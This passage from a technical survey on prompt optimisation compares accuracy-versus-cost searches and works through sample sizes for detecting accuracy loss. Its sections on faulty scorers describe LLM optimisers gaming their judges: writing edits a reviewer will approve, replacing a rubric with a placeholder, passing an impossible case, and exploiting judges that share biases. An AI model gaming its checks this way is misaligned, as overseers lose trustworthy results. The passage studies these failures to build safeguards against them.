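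A front can also contain prompts that no penalty weight would select. Suppose CROP's prompt did not exist and another LogiQA prompt scored 61.5% with 181 tokens. At every λ, either the step-by-step prompt or the answer-only prompt would have a higher weighted score. A developer who needs a score of at least 61% would still want the new prompt, which uses a third as many tokens as the step-by-step one.

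### CRAFT

*CRAFT* (Kumar, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) compared a Pareto search with the alternatives on six classification and reasoning tasks. GPT-5 both wrote the prompts and answered the questions. The search measures cost as the number of tokens in the prompt and ignores the length of the answers.

CRAFT starts from one hand-written prompt and keeps four from round to round. In each of eight rounds:

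1. One component rewrites the prompts to improve accuracy, and another shortens them by 10% to 20%. Together they produce up to 48 new candidates.
2. The program chooses eight candidates to test. It adds a bonus to the estimated accuracy of prompts with uncertain results, then prefers those on or near the front that these optimistic estimates imply.
3. It tests the eight on one of eight parts of the validation set.
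4. It keeps four prompts, giving priority to those on the front and spreading its choices between the most accurate and the shortest.

The other searches used the same rounds and testing budget. The accuracy-only search, SCULPT, only refined prompts, while the cost-only search, DISTILL, only shortened them but still kept the most accurate results. The weighted searches used both components and ranked candidates by a weighted sum of accuracy and brevity.

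The table gives the best test score among the prompts each search kept, averaged over two runs. The six-task means are calculated from the published results. The last column applies a floor of 95% of the starting prompt's score.

| Search | Best score, mean of six tasks | Best score, Causal Judgement | Shortest prompt above the floor, Causal Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 61.2 | 68.5 | 499 tokens |
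| Accuracy only | 67.1 | 76.9 | 1,784 tokens |
| Cost only (DISTILL) | 64.3 | 68.5 | 140 tokens |
| Weighted, 70% accuracy | 64.5 | 74.2 | 682 tokens |
| Weighted, 50% accuracy | 63.7 | 63.1 | none |
| Weighted, 30% accuracy | 61.1 | 65.5 | 103 tokens |
| CRAFT | 68.4 | 74.2 | 351 tokens |

On Causal Judgement, which asks whether one event caused another, the equally weighted search kept only prompts that the accuracy floor would have rejected. But CRAFT did not enforce the floor during its search either. Kumar and colleagues used it only to report results.

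Noise probably contributed to that failure. The search that gave accuracy 30% of the weight did better on this task than the one that gave it 50%, which is the opposite of what the weights should produce. The validation set had 37 questions, so each round tested prompts on fewer than five questions on average.

The weighted searches also used a weak form of the method, because they rescaled accuracy and length to run from 0 to 1 among the current candidates. If a round had only two candidates, one more accurate and one shorter, equal weights would produce a tie whether the accuracy gap was 1 point or 20. With a 30% weight on accuracy, the shorter prompt would always win. A fixed penalty per token does not have this problem, so the experiment does not show that a carefully chosen λ would fail.

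CRAFT had a higher mean score than accuracy-only search across six tasks only because of Formal Fallacies, where it scored 90.4 against 73.9. On the other five tasks, accuracy-only search averaged 65.8 and CRAFT 64.0. CRAFT's clearer advantage is finding much shorter prompts at similar accuracy. It ranked first on a combined measure of accuracy, cost and coverage of the front, and third on cost alone.

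DISTILL's result suggests a simpler approach. It generated only shorter prompts and kept the most accurate ones, so it needed no penalty weight. Across the six tasks, its shortest qualifying prompts averaged 242 tokens, compared with 560 for the starting prompts. Its best scores were about the same as the starting scores, except on Formal Fallacies, where the score rose by almost 20 points.

Earlier Pareto searches such as *MOPrompt* (2025) also counted only prompt tokens. *MO-CAPO* (Büssing, Schlager and colleagues, 2026) included answer tokens and weighted each kind of token by its price. By its figures for Claude Opus 4.6, cutting 100 answer tokens lowers the cost as much as cutting about 935 prompt tokens. This measure of cost is more realistic, but it also makes prompts that don't elicit reasoning look cheaper, so developers still need to limit how much accuracy can be lost.

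Büssing and colleagues also tested the prompts a user would receive. For each of 500 preferences between accuracy and cost, they chose the best prompt on the development questions and scored it on 500 held-out questions. MO-CAPO did better than an established Pareto method in 8 of 12 combinations of model and task. In one combination, the unoptimised instructions beat both methods. A prompt can reach the Pareto front through a lucky score, so the prompts on a front need held-out testing as much as a single winning prompt does.

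### How many examples a two-point loss requires

A developer who sets a two-point limit must be able to detect a two-point loss. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluation results, a two-point gap is often within the noise even with a few thousand questions.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends running both systems on the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. Hard questions then lower both scores together and mostly cancel out. The number of questions required is

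n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × V / δ².

Here δ is the loss to detect and V is the variance of the difference on a single question. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real loss, the term in brackets is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, and its square is about 7.85.

With one right-or-wrong answer per prompt, the difference on each question is −1, 0 or +1. If the prompts disagree in correctness on a share d of the questions, V = d − δ². Suppose the old prompt alone is right on 6% of questions and the new prompt alone is right on 4%. Then d is 0.10, δ is 0.02, and

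n = 7.85 × (0.10 − 0.0004) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,950.

| Comparison | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Same questions, prompts disagree on 4% | about 780 |
| Same questions, prompts disagree on 10% | about 1,950 |
| Same questions, prompts disagree on 20% | about 3,900 |
| Separate questions, accuracies of 80% and 78% | about 6,500 per prompt |

The earlier figure of 3,200 questions per prompt came from setting the loss equal to two standard errors, which gives only about an even chance of detecting it. If two prompts are tested on the same 300 questions and their results differ on 10% of them, the smallest loss a developer could reliably detect is about 5 percentage points. Many validation sets used in prompt search have fewer than 300 questions.

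Averaging the scores of several answers to each question reduces the noise from the model's random choices. In Miller's worked example, which has 198 questions of evenly spread difficulty, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 12.9 points to 6.8. These figures correct an error in the example, which gives the variance of the difference between two scores as 1/9. It should be 1/12, because each score has variance 1/12 and their correlation is 0.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that averaging on a set of 164 questions reduces the standard error of a paired comparison from about 4 points to 1 or 2. Repeated answers cannot show how a prompt handles kinds of question that are missing from the set.

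A loss of accuracy that is not statistically significant may still be real. With fewer validation questions, the significance test that Shah and colleagues used to choose λ = 0.2 would have allowed larger losses. A safer rule accepts the shorter prompt only if the confidence interval excludes a loss of more than two points. If the prompts are equally accurate and disagree on 10% of questions, a one-sided test of this kind needs about 1,550 questions to have an 80% chance of accepting the shorter prompt.

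*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses another check, comparing a system with itself, and a developer could do the same in prompt search. The optimiser could enter the current prompt as if it were a new candidate. If the acceptance test often reports an improvement, the test is accepting noise.

Testing every candidate on 2,000 questions would be expensive. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes one production run in which evaluation used about 45 million tokens, while diagnosing errors, writing the change and reviewing it used about 15,000. A search can save money by using small shared batches to reject weak prompts, as MO-CAPO does, and running the large test only on the few that remain.

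The final test needs questions that played no part in the search. Wahi points out that even a single overall score leaks information if the developer uses it repeatedly to choose prompts or decide when to stop. A developer who tests 20 finished prompts on the final set and picks the best has used that set for validation, so the winning prompt's score is again likely to be inflated by the winner's curse.

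### Checks on a faulty scorer

Some protection against a faulty scorer has to come from outside it. PROCTOR, the system in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, applies three tests to each proposed change:

1. Code checks the edit. It rejects a change that adds more than one example, edits more than two instructions, tells the agent to use files or outside tools, or breaks the required output format. The limit on edits rises to five when the prompt needs restructuring.
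2. A language model called the Teacher reviews the text. It considers whether the change is general, concise and possible for the agent to follow.
3. The program applies the change and runs the training cases again. It keeps the change only if the pass rate is at least as high as before.

The Teacher cannot overrule a rejection by the code. If it could, it would be another judge whose decision is final, and the optimiser could learn to write changes it will approve. That risk remains within a round, because the optimiser can revise a rejected change up to three times and retains the Teacher's objections.

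Over about fifty iterations, the system recorded 13 rejections or reversals. Six were changes the Teacher had approved that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Reading a proposed edit was evidently a poor way to predict its effect. Of the other seven changes, three told the agent to use files or commands, two added too many examples, one replaced the rubric with a placeholder, and one passed a case that should have been impossible.

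These counts overstate the harm prevented. The optimiser's instructions allowed three examples per change while the code allowed one, so the two rejections for extra examples may reflect that mismatch rather than bad prompts. Wahi also did not run the same searches without the checks, so nobody knows how many of the rejected changes would have survived.

The acceptance rule has gaps too. When a corrupted label made the tax rules look harmful, deleting them raised the pass rate. Such a deletion adds no examples, calls no tools and can leave the output format intact, so only the Teacher could block it. The rule also accepts ties, and deleting the refund rule would leave the pass rate unchanged on a suite with no group bookings. A suite of 17 randomly chosen cases has a 71% chance of containing none.

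A developer could look for bad labels by having a person review every case whose result changes after an edit, which in a small suite is often only one or two cases. For the tax rules, this review would have exposed the wrong label. PROCTOR does not include this step.

Using several judges makes it harder to exploit the weakness of any one of them. If three judges each approve 20% of bad answers, a majority approves only about 10% when their mistakes are independent, but still 20% when they all make the same mistakes. In the second case, an optimiser can raise that share by producing more answers of the kind they misjudge. Wahi warns that different judges may share a preference for long answers or familiar phrases. The evidence for panels of judges comes from ordinary model evaluation, and the evidence for groups of reward models comes from training, so their value in prompt search is untested.

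Grading with a different judge might expose a prompt that copied words the first judge scored highly, but it would not reveal that a prompt had memorised the test cases. A final evaluation therefore needs both questions and a grading method that the search did not use.

PROCTOR also holds back some cases, but most of its held-out sets contain four to eight cases. In the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. Wahi presents the similar gains as evidence that the improvement generalises, but the held-out gain amounts to two cases.

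### When the optimiser changes nothing

An optimiser can also avoid harm by leaving the prompt unchanged when no change helps. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) optimised the instructions for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in two simulated environments. They divided the instructions into four sections, covering the agent's role, strategy, output format and rules for correcting mistakes. All four sections started empty, and GEPA wrote the text.

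In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, optimising only the section on correcting mistakes raised success from 64.2% to 76.1%. One of the new rules was not to repeat an action that had just failed. In WebShop, where an agent buys products that match a description, every section stayed empty, even when the search spent its whole budget of 64 runs on the section that had helped in ALFWorld.

Nguyen and colleagues interpret the WebShop result as evidence that the optimiser did not exploit a score that is easier to game. The experiment shows only that the search found no change that passed its tests. Nobody had planted an exploit or demonstrated that one existed, so it is unknown whether the search would have rejected one. If WebShop used the same batch sizes as ALFWorld, 64 runs would also have allowed only about ten proposals, all written by a 7-billion-parameter model.

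The study also accidentally compared a prompt with itself. On 80 WebShop sessions, the agent scored 0.518 with the original empty instructions and 0.545 after the four-section search, which had also left every section empty. According to the paper, identical instructions produce identical runs, but these scores differ by 2.7 points (p = 0.054). Either the runs varied despite the fixed settings or the instructions differed in some unreported way. A developer who saw the same gain after a real edit might well have accepted the edit.

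### Finding deleted instructions

Sanitisation can remove an exploit that the final prompt states openly, but it can miss a deleted instruction because the final prompt contains no trace of it. Comparing the new prompt with earlier versions shows the deletion, provided the optimiser has not rewritten everything else. CROP and TextGrad write a whole new prompt each time, so a missing rule can be hard to distinguish from one that the model has merged or reworded. PROCTOR's small edits and ACE's separate entries are easier to compare. The developer should also compare the final prompt with the original, because many small edits can add up to a large change. Limits on edits or prompt length do not prevent harmful deletions, since a single permitted edit can remove an important rule.

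The comparison shows what changed in the text, but the effect of the change still needs to be tested. On a random set of 500 questions, deleting the refund rule would cause about two extra errors, which could easily be chance. On 50 group bookings collected for this test, the deletion would cause about ten. If no other answers change, the probability that all ten changes would go the same way by chance is about 0.002.

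These results need their own minimum accuracy, because an overall average would hide them again. Whoever writes a rule for a rare or dangerous case could add a few test questions for it at the same time, and the optimiser could reject any prompt that fails them. The tests should include cases where the rule must not apply, so that a prompt that offers every customer the group refund would fail.

A rule can also stop working while it remains in the prompt. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, four cases timed out because the agent kept trying to open files it could not reach. An instruction to skip the files, placed below an older instruction to read them, fixed two of the four. Moving it above the older instruction and stating that it took priority fixed all four. Because the wording and position changed together, it is unclear which mattered more. Checking only that each rule was still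 present would have missed the problem.
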